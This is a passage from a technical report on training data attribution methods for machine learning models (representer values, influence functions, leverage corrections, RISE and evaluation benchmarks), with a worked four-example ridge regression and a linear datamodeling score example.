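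The choice of λ involves a compromise. A large penalty pulls the refitted model away from the original, so the representer values explain a different model. A small penalty keeps the two close but makes the result sensitive to an imperfect fit. Let R be the gradient that remains when the solver stops. Repeating the proof with R in place of zero gives

W = (sum over i of α_i f_iᵀ) + R/(2λ)

A λ of 0.001 multiplies the remaining gradient by 500, and a λ of 0.00001 multiplies it by 50,000. The representer values then no longer add up to the score, and readers can't detect the error from the ranking alone.

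Comparing the sum of the representer values with the refitted model's scores shows whether the solver ran for long enough, and comparing the refitted model's outputs with the original's shows whether λ is too large. Yeh and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10, and found a correlation of almost 1 between the network's output probabilities and those they reconstructed from representer values. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easy to reach, so comparing the raw scores is a stricter test.

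The ranking depends on the penalty λ even when the fit is good. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) computed the top three representer points for one CIFAR-10 image with four values of λ, from 0.00001 to 0.1. All four lists differed, and the three training images listed for the smallest λ appeared in none of the others.

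### What the experiments showed

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the weights help to find and correct wrong labels. They trained a logistic regression on the automobile and horse images from CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, and it reached a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated reviewer checked the training images in order of the size of their weights and corrected the wrong labels. Averaged over five random splits, the reviewer found as many wrong labels this way as with influence functions, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher test accuracy than with influence functions. Both methods did better than checking the images in random order.

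The result is weak evidence about representer values, though. In this experiment the model was trained on the labels themselves, so the weight for the labelled class is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the model's probability for that class. Sorting by this weight gives the same order as sorting by the loss. Like the loss, the weight misses wrong labels that the finished model has fitted, as happened in the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Garima and colleagues.

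The antelope case uses the full method. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on photographs of animals until it reached more than 90% test accuracy. It misclassified 15 of the 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The four training photographs that show antelopes but have a different label were among the most inhibitory for the antelope score in all 12 cases.

The four mislabelled photographs are worth correcting and would be hard to find by browsing the training set, but the evidence that they caused the 12 errors is weaker than it looks. Sui and colleagues found that four CIFAR-10 test images that the model assigned to the same class all had the same top three representer points, in the same order. They attribute this to the training example's own loss gradient, which varies so much between examples that it outweighs the differences between queries. For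 instance, if two training images have similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 to a query but the first has ten times the weight of the second, the first ranks higher for almost any query in the class. The four photographs may therefore also top the list for many of the 166 antelopes that the model classified correctly. Comparing the lists for the two groups would show whether the photographs are specifically related to the errors.

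The score is a sum over the training examples, so its gradient with respect to the query's pixels is also a sum. Yeh and colleagues used this to show how much each training image contributes to the model's sensitivity to each part of a photograph. In a photograph of a zebra, the model was most sensitive to the face, mostly because of a training image in which the face was clearly visible.

The speed advantage is large. The table gives average times for comparing one query with the whole training set.

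| Dataset | Influence functions, per query | Refit, once | Representer values, per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 seconds | 7.1 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Animal photographs | 173 seconds | 12.4 seconds | 0.19 seconds |

A thousand CIFAR-10 queries would take less than two minutes with representer values and about three days with influence functions. Yeh and colleagues also report that, for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, influence functions gave every training image a value of exactly zero, a problem representer values did not have.

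### What the final layer leaves out

All these calculations treat the lower layers as a fixed feature extractor, as Hammoudeh and Lowd put it. But the training examples also shaped the features. If training on a photograph made the lower layers detect antelope horns, the calculations leave out that effect, although every query with horns depends on it.

An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that the final layer misses most of what a network memorizes. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and saved the features of every image. They then repeated their usual procedure with 4,000 random subsets, but trained only a new final layer on each, which cut the training time by a factor of 720.

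| CIFAR-100 | Whole network retrained | Only the final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples with memorization above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |
| Test accuracy with 70% of the data | 72.3% | 75.8% |

The final layer has more than 200,000 parameters, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason. A better explanation is that the features still contained what the original network had learned from the 30% of images left out when each new final layer was trained. This fits the accuracy figures, since the final layers trained on 70% of the images did almost as well as the original network, which reached 75.9% with all of them. When a photograph of an antelope labelled "elephant" is in the original training set, the lower layers learn to place its features among those of the elephants. A new final layer then labels it "elephant" whether or not it was trained on that photograph.

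Retraining only the final layer also distorted how images influenced each other. Feldman and Zhang still found 457 pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.15, but they saw no visual similarity in most of them.

Representer values can therefore sum exactly to the output and still reveal little about what the model would do without an example. Like retraining only the final layers, the refit misses an example's effect on the features, so a memorized example whose features already make it easy to classify correctly gets a small weight. Yeh and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to hidden layers, with a different loss for the refit. But applying it there divides a hidden neuron's output among the training examples, not the class score that depends on that neuron.

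The problem recurs in newer uses of the idea. *TICDA* (2026) studies models that classify the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows in their input, without further training. It fits a penalized linear layer to the model's internal representations, so every labelled row contributes to the fitted parameters. But each row's representation already depends on all the other rows and their labels, so leaving a row out of the linear fit does not remove its effect on the other representations.

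### A version without the penalty

Sui and colleagues wanted to explain the original model instead of a refitted one. Let W be the original final layer, which they assume to be close to a stationary point. They take one small step that increases the loss, which leads to nearby weights W′. If G_i is the gradient of the loss on example i at W′, and H is the Hessian there, a first-order expansion of the gradient gives

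W ≈ W′ − (1/n) × (sum over i of H⁻¹G_i)

Multiplying by the features of the query splits its scores into one term per training example:

contribution of example i ≈ (1/n) W′f_q − (1/n) (H⁻¹G_i) f_q

This formula contains no λ. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, changing the step size by a factor of 20 left the top three training images unchanged. Different queries from the same class produced different lists.

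The first part of the formula is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on the second part, which is very close to an influence function. Sui and colleagues show the four most positive and four most negative training images for each of three randomly chosen test images. Their method selects 22 of the same 24 images as influence functions, while the original representer method selects only one.

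The shares are also harder to interpret. The equal shares add up to W′f_q, which is nearly the whole score because W′ is close to W. The parts that differ between examples add up only to the small change caused by the step. The method therefore ranks the examples in a way that better suits each query, but it no longer divides most of the output meaningfully.

The gain in label repair was small. After a reviewer checked 40% of the training images of horses and cars, the new method had found about 60 more wrong labels than the original one, a difference of 3%. On film reviews the difference was about 1%. Sui and colleagues warn that their assumption can fail when developers stop training a model early to prevent overfitting. Their method still uses only the final layer, so the objection about memorization remains.

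### Other weights and other similarities

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, keep the product of a weight and a similarity but allow other choices for both. They justify this form with six axioms about the effect of a training example on a query:

- Efficiency: the effects of all the training examples add up to the model's output.
- Self-explanation: a training example that has no effect on itself has no effect on any query.
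- Symmetric zero: if two examples each affect themselves and the first has no effect on the second, the second has no effect on the first.
- Symmetric cycle: for any loop of training examples, multiplying the effects around the loop gives the same result in both directions.
- Continuity: a tiny change to the query cannot make an effect jump.
- Irreducibility: the matrix of effects among any set of training examples has a determinant of at least zero.

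Tsai and colleagues prove that a score satisfies the last five axioms exactly when it has the form

α_i K(i, q)

where α_i does not depend on the query and K is a continuous, positive-definite kernel. Efficiency also holds if the model itself is a weighted sum of such kernel terms. Otherwise it can hold only approximately.

The symmetric-cycle axiom shows why the two factors separate. Multiplying the scores around a loop of three examples gives α_1α_2α_3 times the same three similarities in either direction. But the effects of removing examples need not obey the axioms. Leaving out an ordinary photograph may change the model's answer on a borderline photograph but not on the omitted one, which violates self-explanation. The theorem therefore supports the form of the score only for someone who accepts the axioms.

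Writing an output as a sum over training examples, with each contributing a weight times a similarity, is useful for comparing methods. The original representer method takes its similarity from the final-layer features and its weights from a refit. Influence functions use the derivative of the training loss as the weight and include the inverse Hessian in the similarity. TracIn, when applied to the model's output, adds up one such product for each checkpoint. Similarity can also be measured with the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the gradients of the output with respect to all the parameters. The weights can also come from the training run, by adding up an example's loss derivative each time training uses it.

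To compare these choices, Tsai and colleagues removed the most negative training examples for a query, up to 10% of the data, and retrained small networks on two-class problems. The table shows how much the model's score for the query rose on average, so higher is better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
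| Final-layer similarity, weights from the training run | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Neural tangent kernel, weights from the training run | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Influence functions (final layer only for text) | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The first two rows use the same final-layer features. Taking the weights from the training run more than doubled the effect on both text datasets, and on three of the four datasets it made more difference than moving from the final layer to all the layers. The original method therefore loses much of its accuracy because it computes the weights from a finished model, in which most loss derivatives are close to zero. Using all the layers still helps, especially on CIFAR-10.

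The form also extends to models without layers. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) replaces the final-layer features with a similarity computed from the trees' structure.

### The output layer of a language model

The final layer of a language model turns the hidden state h, the network's last internal vector, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Let the residual r be the vector of predicted probabilities minus a 1 for the correct token. As in any fully connected layer, the gradient dot product of two positions is then

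(r_1·r_2) × (h_1·h_2)

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents RISE, an attribution method based on this product. The product resembles a representer value but also includes the query's residual, and computing it requires no backward pass through the network.

Ran and colleagues chose the output layer because it has by far the largest gradients. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the squared length of its gradient was up to 27.8 times the average for the other layers. They acknowledge that a large gradient is not necessarily informative, so they also checked how much the hidden states of different tokens differ. The variance of the cosine similarities between hidden states fell in the middle layers and recovered near the last one.

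The residual has tens of thousands of entries, but those for the 128 most probable tokens and the correct one, about 0.24% of the vocabulary, account for 99.6% of its squared length. RISE keeps a small set of such tokens and compresses both factors by random hashing. For 5,000 texts and a model with a billion parameters, its index takes up 61 megabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for RapidIn, which compresses the gradients of all the layers.

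Matching residuals mostly favors examples that share words with the query. RISE therefore adds a second score, computed after mapping the residual into the space of token embeddings, where words with related meanings lie close together. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", this moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth to fourth place among seven candidates, ahead of two advertisements that mention cats and blankets.

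In the main test, Ran and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included texts with the trigger word "howdy!" and then tried to find these texts from outputs that contained the word. For the top 10 results with the billion-parameter model, RISE had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.740 for TrackStar, another gradient-based method, and 0.120 for RapidIn. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, however, TrackStar was slightly better than RISE at separating financial from medical texts, and RapidIn at picking out high-quality text.

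Larger collections were much harder. Among about a million texts, only 5.9% of the top 10 results contained the trigger, compared with 3.0% for BM25, a standard word-matching method.

A second experiment used RISE to select 5,000 training texts from a pool of 50,000, of which 10% were high-quality. Of the texts RISE selected, 87.6% were high-quality, compared with 65.1% for TrackStar and 63.8% for BM25. A small model that continued training on RISE's selection predicted other high-quality texts much better than one trained on TrackStar's. However, the model trained on RISE's selection scored 26.6% on a test of science questions, while a model trained on random texts scored 28.3%.

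### Whether the results conflict

The finding of only 38 memorized examples is compatible with the success of RISE because the two studies tested different things. Feldman and Zhang tested what changes when the final layer is trained without an example while the features stay the same. Ran and colleagues tested whether gradients at the output layer can identify texts of the same kind as the query. The lower layers may have done most of the memorizing and still pass on features that make related texts easy to recognize. RISE even gives useful scores to texts that the model never trained on and so cannot have memorized.

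The later study by Yeh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this. They got better TracIn scores from the word embeddings than from the last layer, and attributed the difference to the cancellation effect. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) confirms that the embeddings have the least cancellation but disputes the conclusion. It shows that averages over a layer hide large differences between individual weights, and proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve an influence estimate.

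The type of model probably matters too. In a two-class classifier with cross-entropy, the two entries of the residual are equal and opposite, so a single number describes the error. In a language model, the residual has an entry for every token in the vocabulary and shows which wrong tokens the model gave probability to, so the output layer has far more detail for telling examples apart. Ran and colleagues argue that findings about classifiers aren't enough to draw conclusions about models that generate text.

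The tests also differ. Yeh and colleagues removed examples and retrained the model, whereas the retrieval tests for RISE count a text as correct if it contains the trigger or belongs to the right category. A text can pass such a test even if removing it would not change the model, for instance because hundreds of other texts contain the same trigger. Removing the texts that RISE ranks highest and retraining the language model would show whether its scores also predict counterfactual influence.

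## How the quantities are related, with one worked example

Gradient dot products, influence functions and representer values combine the same few parts in different ways. The simplest case is a model with a single output. Let x be the input to its final layer, s the output, and e the rate at which the loss falls as the output rises. For the squared loss ½(s − y)², this error term is y − s, the label minus the output. As for any fully connected layer, the gradient dot product of a training example z and a query q is then the product of their errors and the similarity of their inputs:

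e_z × e_q × (x_z·x_q)

In their paper on word embeddings, Yeh and colleagues show that influence functions, TracIn and representer values all follow this pattern of training error, query error and similarity. For the final layer, with H as the Hessian of the summed training loss and its penalty, the factors are:

| Score | Training error | Query error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | e_z | e_q | x_z·x_q |
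| Gradient cosine | sign of e_z | sign of e_q | cosine of x_z and x_q |
| Influence function | e_z | e_q | x_z·H⁻¹x_q |
| Representer value | e_z/(2λn) | 1 | x_z·x_q |

With several classes, the error terms become vectors, and the influence function no longer splits so neatly because the Hessian mixes the classes.

With a single output, the query error e_q is the same for every training example. Dropping it from the influence scores changes their size but keeps the examples in the same order, or reverses the order if e_q is negative. If the model fits the query almost perfectly, e_q is close to zero and so is every influence. This probably explains the all-zero scores that Yeh and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. For roughly 200 more of their 1,000 test images, the largest influence was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic starts to lose precision at around 10⁻³⁸, so some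 of these rankings may be partly due to rounding error.

The cosine discards the size of both error terms, which is why it can't rank a training set by self-influence.

### Four training examples

A model with two parameters is small enough to work out every score by hand, including the result of retraining. The model is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the squared length of θ. It has no constant term, so its output is s = θ·x. The training set has four examples:

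- Examples 1 and 2 are identical, with x = (1, 0) and y = 1.
- Example 3 has the same input, x = (1, 0), but the wrong label, y = −1.
- Example 4 is unique, with x = (0, 1) and y = 1.

Training minimizes the sum of the four squared losses plus ½‖θ‖². In the notation of the representer theorem, this means 2λn = 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives one equation per parameter:

3θ₁ − (1 + 1 − 1) + θ₁ = 0, so θ₁ = 0.25

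θ₂ − 1 + θ₂ = 0, so θ₂ = 0.5

The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 2. The 4 comes from three examples and the penalty, and the 2 from one example and the penalty.

We keep the penalty at ½‖θ‖² when we remove an example. If we held λ fixed instead, the total penalty would shrink as n fell from 4 to 3, and removing example 1 would raise θ₂ from 0.5 to 0.571 even though examples 1 and 4 share no features.

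| | Example 1 (one of two copies) | Example 3 (mislabelled) | Example 4 (unique) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and label | 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 and −1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Representer weight | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.5 |
| Squared gradient length | 0.5625 | 1.5625 | 0.25 |
| Self-influence by influence function | 0.141 | 0.391 | 0.125 |
| Self-influence by removal (rise in own loss) | 0.219 | 0.608 | 0.375 |

All four measures rank the mislabelled example first, if we ignore the sign of the representer weight. But only removal ranks the unique example above the duplicated one.

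Without example 1, the training set has one label of 1 and one of −1 at the input (1, 0), so the output there is 0. Without example 4, only the penalty acts on θ₂, so the output at (0, 1) is also 0. In both cases, the loss on the removed example rises to 0.5, from 0.281 for example 1 and from 0.125 for example 4. The loss on example 4 started lower because training on it had moved the output further towards its label. The other three measures use the error that remains after training, so they give example 4 a low score because the model learned it well.

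Summing squared gradients over checkpoints, as TracIn does, doesn't help here. If gradient descent starts at θ = 0 and takes small steps on the full objective, the error on example 4 is never larger than the error on example 1, so no choice of checkpoints can rank the unique example above example 1.

### Leverage

The difference between examples 1 and 4 comes from their leverage, which measures how far an example determines its own fit. In ridge regression it is

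h = x·H⁻¹x

Raising an example's label by a small amount raises the model's output on that example by h times that amount, where h is the example's leverage. Examples 1, 2 and 3 each have a leverage of 1/4, and example 4 has a leverage of 1/2. Leverage depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so the mislabelled example has the same leverage as the two correct ones beside it. Some statisticians call leverage itself "self-influence", but this report uses the term differently.

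Leverage makes it possible to calculate the effect of removal without retraining. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the result for ridge regression:

error without the example = e/(1 − h)

*Designing for Prediction* (2026) includes a short derivation, which holds exactly for any set of inputs as long as h is below 1:

1. Removing an example subtracts x xᵀ from H and y x from the sum of inputs weighted by their labels.
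2. A standard formula for updating an inverse gives (H − x xᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹x xᵀH⁻¹/(1 − h).
3. Multiplying out, the new parameters are θ − H⁻¹x e/(1 − h), so the output on the example changes by −h e/(1 − h).

The error on example 1 grows from 0.75 to 0.75/0.75 = 1, and the error on example 4 grows from 0.5 to 0.5/0.5 = 1. The error on the mislabelled example goes from −1.25 to −1.67.

The influence function gives a self-influence of e²h. Comparing this with the actual rise in loss shows how much it underestimates:

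actual rise / influence function = (1 − h/2)/(1 − h)²

The ratio is 1.56 for a leverage of 1/4 and 3 for a leverage of 1/2. The gap arises partly because the influence function uses the Hessian of the full training set, which still includes the example's own curvature, and partly because it treats the loss as linear, although the loss rises faster as the error grows. For example 4, removing the example's curvature from the Hessian raises the estimate from 0.125 to 0.25, and also accounting for the loss's nonlinearity raises it to 0.375.

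For an opponent, the two errors partly cancel. Removing the mislabelled example lowers the loss on example 1 by 0.226, and the influence function predicts a drop of 0.234. A close match on one pair therefore doesn't guarantee that both approximations are good.

The underestimate becomes extreme when an example is far from the rest. Suppose that example 4 has the input (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). Its leverage and output both rise to 0.99, which leaves an error of about 0.01. Removing the example still lowers the output to 0, so self-influence by removal rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The influence function falls from 0.125 to 0.0001, and the squared gradient length from 0.25 to 0.01. The model's output for this input depends entirely on this example, yet both gradient scores are close to zero. A similar problem occurred in the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks that had memorized their wrong labels.

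The uncertainty score of Tailor and colleagues also depends on leverage. In this regression, if the noise variance is 1, the score of an example with itself as the query reduces to −½ ln(1 − h), which is 0.144 for each of the first three examples and 0.347 for the unique one. The score ranks the unique example first but is the same for the mislabelled example and the two correct ones.

#### Correcting influence functions for leverage

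*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes dividing each example's influence on the parameters by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. For logistic regression, h = p(1 − p) x·H⁻¹x, where p is the predicted probability. The correction takes little extra computation once the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is available.

Rescaled influence functions were tested on logistic regressions that classify images, sounds and texts from precomputed features. The tests compared the predicted changes with the actual changes after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting the model. Ordinary influence functions typically predicted too small a change, while the rescaled version was close to the actual change on most datasets.

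The size of the gap depends on the number of features. The examples' leverages add up to at most the number of parameters, so with 512 features and 40,000 film reviews the average leverage is at most 0.013. The two versions nearly agreed here. When Rubinstein and Hopkins used fewer of the reviews, ordinary influence functions became less accurate. On a set of dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples, ordinary influence functions were accurate only with a strong penalty, which lowers every leverage.

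If all examples have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h changes the scores but not their order. This explains the common observation that influence functions rank the effects of removals well even when they underestimate them. The ranking can fail when leverages differ, as in the four-example model. It also failed in one of the tests, on photographs of cats and dogs, where the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how the researchers chose the examples to remove.

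Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested a case close to that of a memorized wrong label. They added a test photograph to the training set with a wrong label, such as an automobile labeled "truck", and estimated how much removing it would change the model's output on that photograph. Ordinary influence functions again tended to underestimate the effect, and the rescaled version came much closer.

### Why a share of an output is not an effect of removal

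At the input (1, 0), the representer values of examples 1, 2 and 3 are 0.75, 0.75 and −1.25, which add up to the output, 0.25. Removing example 1 lowers the output by 0.25, which is less than its representer value of 0.75.

The other examples take over part of its share. After retraining, the value of example 2 is 1 and that of example 3 is −1. Each has risen by 0.25, which makes up for 0.5 of the missing 0.75. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives a formula that shows why this happens:

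α = (K + 2λn I)⁻¹y

Here α lists the representer weights, y lists the labels, I is the identity matrix, and K is the table of dot products between all pairs of training inputs. Because of the matrix inverse, each weight depends on every example whose input has a nonzero dot product with its own, either directly or through a chain of other examples. A representer value is therefore specific to one training set and can change when examples are added or removed.

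For squared loss, the leave-one-out formula puts the representer value and the effect of removal in the same form. The contribution of example z to the output on a query q is

e_z × (x_z·M⁻¹x_q)

and only the matrix M differs. The table applies this to each example's own input.

| | What M includes | Example 1 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer value | The penalty | 0.75/1 = 0.75 | −1.25/1 = −1.25 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |
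| Effect of removal | The penalty and the other examples | 0.75/3 = 0.25 | −1.25/3 = −0.42 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |
| Influence function | The penalty and all the examples | 0.75/4 = 0.19 | −1.25/4 = −0.31 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |

A representer value is the effect that removing an example would have if only the penalty constrained the parameters. Example 4 meets this condition because it shares no features with the others, so its representer value and the effect of removing it are both 0.5. In the case of example 1, two other examples also constrain the first parameter, and the effect of removal is a third of the representer value.

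The effects of removal don't add up to the output either. At (1, 0) their sum is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.42, or about 0.08, while the output is 0.25. Shares therefore can't both add up to the output and predict what happens after a deletion.

### Removing both copies

Removing either example 1 or example 2 alone raises the removed example's loss by 0.219. Removing both raises the loss on each by 0.844, almost four times as much, because only the mislabelled example is left at that input and the output falls from 0.25 to −0.5.

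The two copies together have the same leverage as the unique example. If both labels rise by a small amount, the output rises by half that amount. When both copies are removed from training, the error on each is 0.75/(1 − 0.5) = 1.5, compared with 1 when only one is removed.

No method that adds up separate scores gets this right:

| Method | Predicted fall in output when both copies leave |
|---|---|
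| Influence functions | 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 |
| Rescaled influence functions | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Representer values | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 |
| Retraining | 0.75 |

Each rescaled score corrects for the curvature that its own copy contributes, but it is still calculated with the other copy in the training set. The accuracy guarantee of Rubinstein and Hopkins requires that the removed examples overlap little, and identical copies overlap completely. Representer values overestimate the change, because removing both copies moves the value of example 3 from −1.25 to −0.5, which offsets half of the contribution lost with the copies. The representer values predict the right change, from 0.25 to 0, only when all three examples at that input are removed.

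A Newton step handles groups better because it recalculates the Hessian without the whole group. Here that Hessian is 2, from the penalty and example 3, so the step divides the combined error of 1.5 by 2 and gets the exact answer, 0.75. The step is exact for any squared loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse logistic regression with random, normally distributed inputs and many more examples than features. When a single example is removed, the influence function's error is larger than the Newton step's by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. With 100 features the factor is about ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every new group, so it is rarely practical for large models.

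### What carries over to deep networks

The split into errors and similarity follows from algebra for any network with a linear final layer. The representer theorem also holds for any such network that meets its conditions. But the theorem doesn't imply that representer values equal the effects of removal, and the four-example model is a counterexample to any general claim that they do.

The leverage formula also applies to a final layer trained on fixed features. It is exact for squared loss and, judging by the logistic regressions, often a good approximation for cross-entropy. But, like representer values, it leaves out an example's effect on the features.

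For a whole network, leverage is only an analogy. The features change during training, the network may never reach a minimum, and removing an example can lead to a different solution. The direction of the effect still holds in the retraining experiments, where Meeus and colleagues found much lower self-influence for records with near-duplicates. But no simple formula gives its size, and the factors of 1.56 and 3 apply only to this example.

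The benefit of the inverse Hessian is also uncertain in networks. In the deletion tests of Tsai and colleagues, including it in the similarity over all layers, with weights from the training run, raised the average effect by only 4% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10, with overlapping confidence intervals. On both text datasets, where they used it only for the final layer, the effect fell by more than half. A poorly estimated inverse may be worse than none, because it magnifies errors in the directions with the least curvature.

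In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off using a different standard of comparison. They trained finished models further and measured how sensitive the models were to individual training examples. Methods without a Hessian sometimes predicted this sensitivity well, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate. Further training starts from a model that has already learned from the example, so these results don't show how well either kind of method predicts the result of training from scratch without it.

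## Testing whether an attribution score is right

For the four-example regression, we can work out the result of retraining with a few lines of algebra and use it to calculate the error of every score. For a deep network, we can find that error only by experiment. Researchers use four kinds of test, from weakest to strongest: looking at the top-ranked examples, checking whether a method finds errors or facts planted in the data, removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, and predicting the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data.

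### Plausible neighbours

Many papers show a query next to its highest-scoring training examples. If these look unrelated to the query, the code or the choice of layers may be wrong. If they look related, the score responds to some kind of similarity, but the model might have behaved the same way without them. Near-duplicates look the most convincing, but each may have almost no counterfactual influence while the others remain in the training set.

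Text overlap and separate embedding models also return plausible neighbours, even though they don't use the trained model. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 60 pairs of neighbour lists by hand. The lists from BM25, a word-matching method, often followed repeated prompt templates. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings tended to group examples by the form of the answer. Some of their lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Such a list might reflect something about the model or only the format bias of gradients, and we can't tell which by inspecting it.

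### Planted errors and planted facts

Planting errors in the training data gives a test with a known answer, and training loss is the baseline to beat. But the experiments on Natural Questions showed that a method can find artificial errors and miss natural ones.

With language models, researchers can plant facts instead. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts that it could learn only from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, a new function always returns the same value. In another, made-up rules send objects to different queues depending on a single property. The queries use wording that appears in none of the documents teaching the facts. If N documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top N.

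Earlier benchmarks differed from one another in several ways at once, which made their conflicting results hard to explain. Yu and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time:

- **Repetition:** Going from 1 to 50 documents per function cut the recall of TRAK from about 0.9 to below 0.1. For EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45.
- **Distractors:** These documents copy the wording of the queries but describe an irrelevant function. Adding one for every fact document brought TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered that of EK-FAC.
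- **Number of facts:** This made less difference.

All other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 on the functions, and no gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the rules. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the rules' key words appear in both the queries and the documents. Similarity of final-layer hidden states did poorly.

Two changes greatly improved the gradient methods. The cross-entropy gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so tokens with p close to 1 contribute almost nothing. Yu and colleagues remove this factor by using the gradient of the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). They also average the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, because averaging over every token would dilute the scores of the few that state the fact.

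In one setting with 50 functions, 50 documents for each function and 2,500 distractors, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01, no better than picking at random from the 5,000 documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, using log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

Recall, like the retrieval tests for RISE, doesn't measure counterfactual influence. When 50 documents teach the same fact, a perfect estimate of leave-one-out influence could fail the test. Dropping the factor 1 − p also departs from the training loss, and it made Koh and Liang's scores less accurate. Dropping it may help here because the scores come from the finished model, where p is close to 1 even for tokens that had large gradients early in training.

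### Removing the top-ranked examples

Removing training examples and retraining the model measures their actual effect. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues chose 100 test examples that their models classified correctly with all five random seeds. For each one, they removed the training examples with the highest positive scores, retrained the model with three seeds and checked whether it now misclassified the test example. A method is better if it changes more predictions with fewer removals.

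Random removal is an easy baseline to beat. Removing images of the query's own class tends to lower that class's score, so even a crude similarity measure will do better than chance. Bae and colleagues therefore also compared their method with similarity of internal representations. For text, word overlap is another strong baseline, and it beat last-layer TracIn in some of Yeh and colleagues' deletion tests. There is little reason to compute gradients unless the gradient method beats both kinds of similarity.

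Yu and colleagues tested their two changes on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark for tracing facts, by removing the top-ranked texts and retraining with eight seeds. The table shows how much factual accuracy fell at the largest number of removals.

| Method | Usual score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK (log-odds only) | 8% | 40% |
| Gradient dot product (log-odds and top ten tokens) | 7% | 23% |
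| EK-FAC (log-odds and top ten tokens) | 30% | 46% |

These results show that the changed scores also find texts the model depends on. Most of the gain came from the log-odds. Restricting the score to ten tokens, which had helped a lot with the invented facts, changed the result by at most six percentage points in either direction.

A removal test measures the combined effect of the top-ranked texts, so it doesn't show which of them mattered or whether the scores further down are right. A negative result is also ambiguous. If hundreds of other texts support the same answer, removing the top 50 may change nothing even though their individual scores are accurate.

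### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores for a query together. Park and colleagues used it to evaluate TRAK. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets S_1, …, S_M of the training set, each usually containing half of it.
2. Train several models on each subset. Let f_j be their average output on the query q.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset: p_j = sum over z in S_j of score(z, q).
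4. Compute the rank correlation between the real outputs and these predictions.

LDS(q) = Spearman[(f_1, …, f_M), (p_1, …, p_M)]

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation. The published figure is normally an average over many queries.

The four-example regression is small enough to use every subset of two examples. Examples 1 and 2 are identical and correctly labelled, example 3 has the wrong label, and example 4 is unique. The query has the input (1, 1), so its output is θ₁ + θ₂. The scores are the influence-function estimates of each example's effect on this output (0.19, 0.19, −0.31 and 0.25) and the representer values (0.75, 0.75, −1.25 and 0.5).

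| Training subset | Output after training | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of representer values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.75 |

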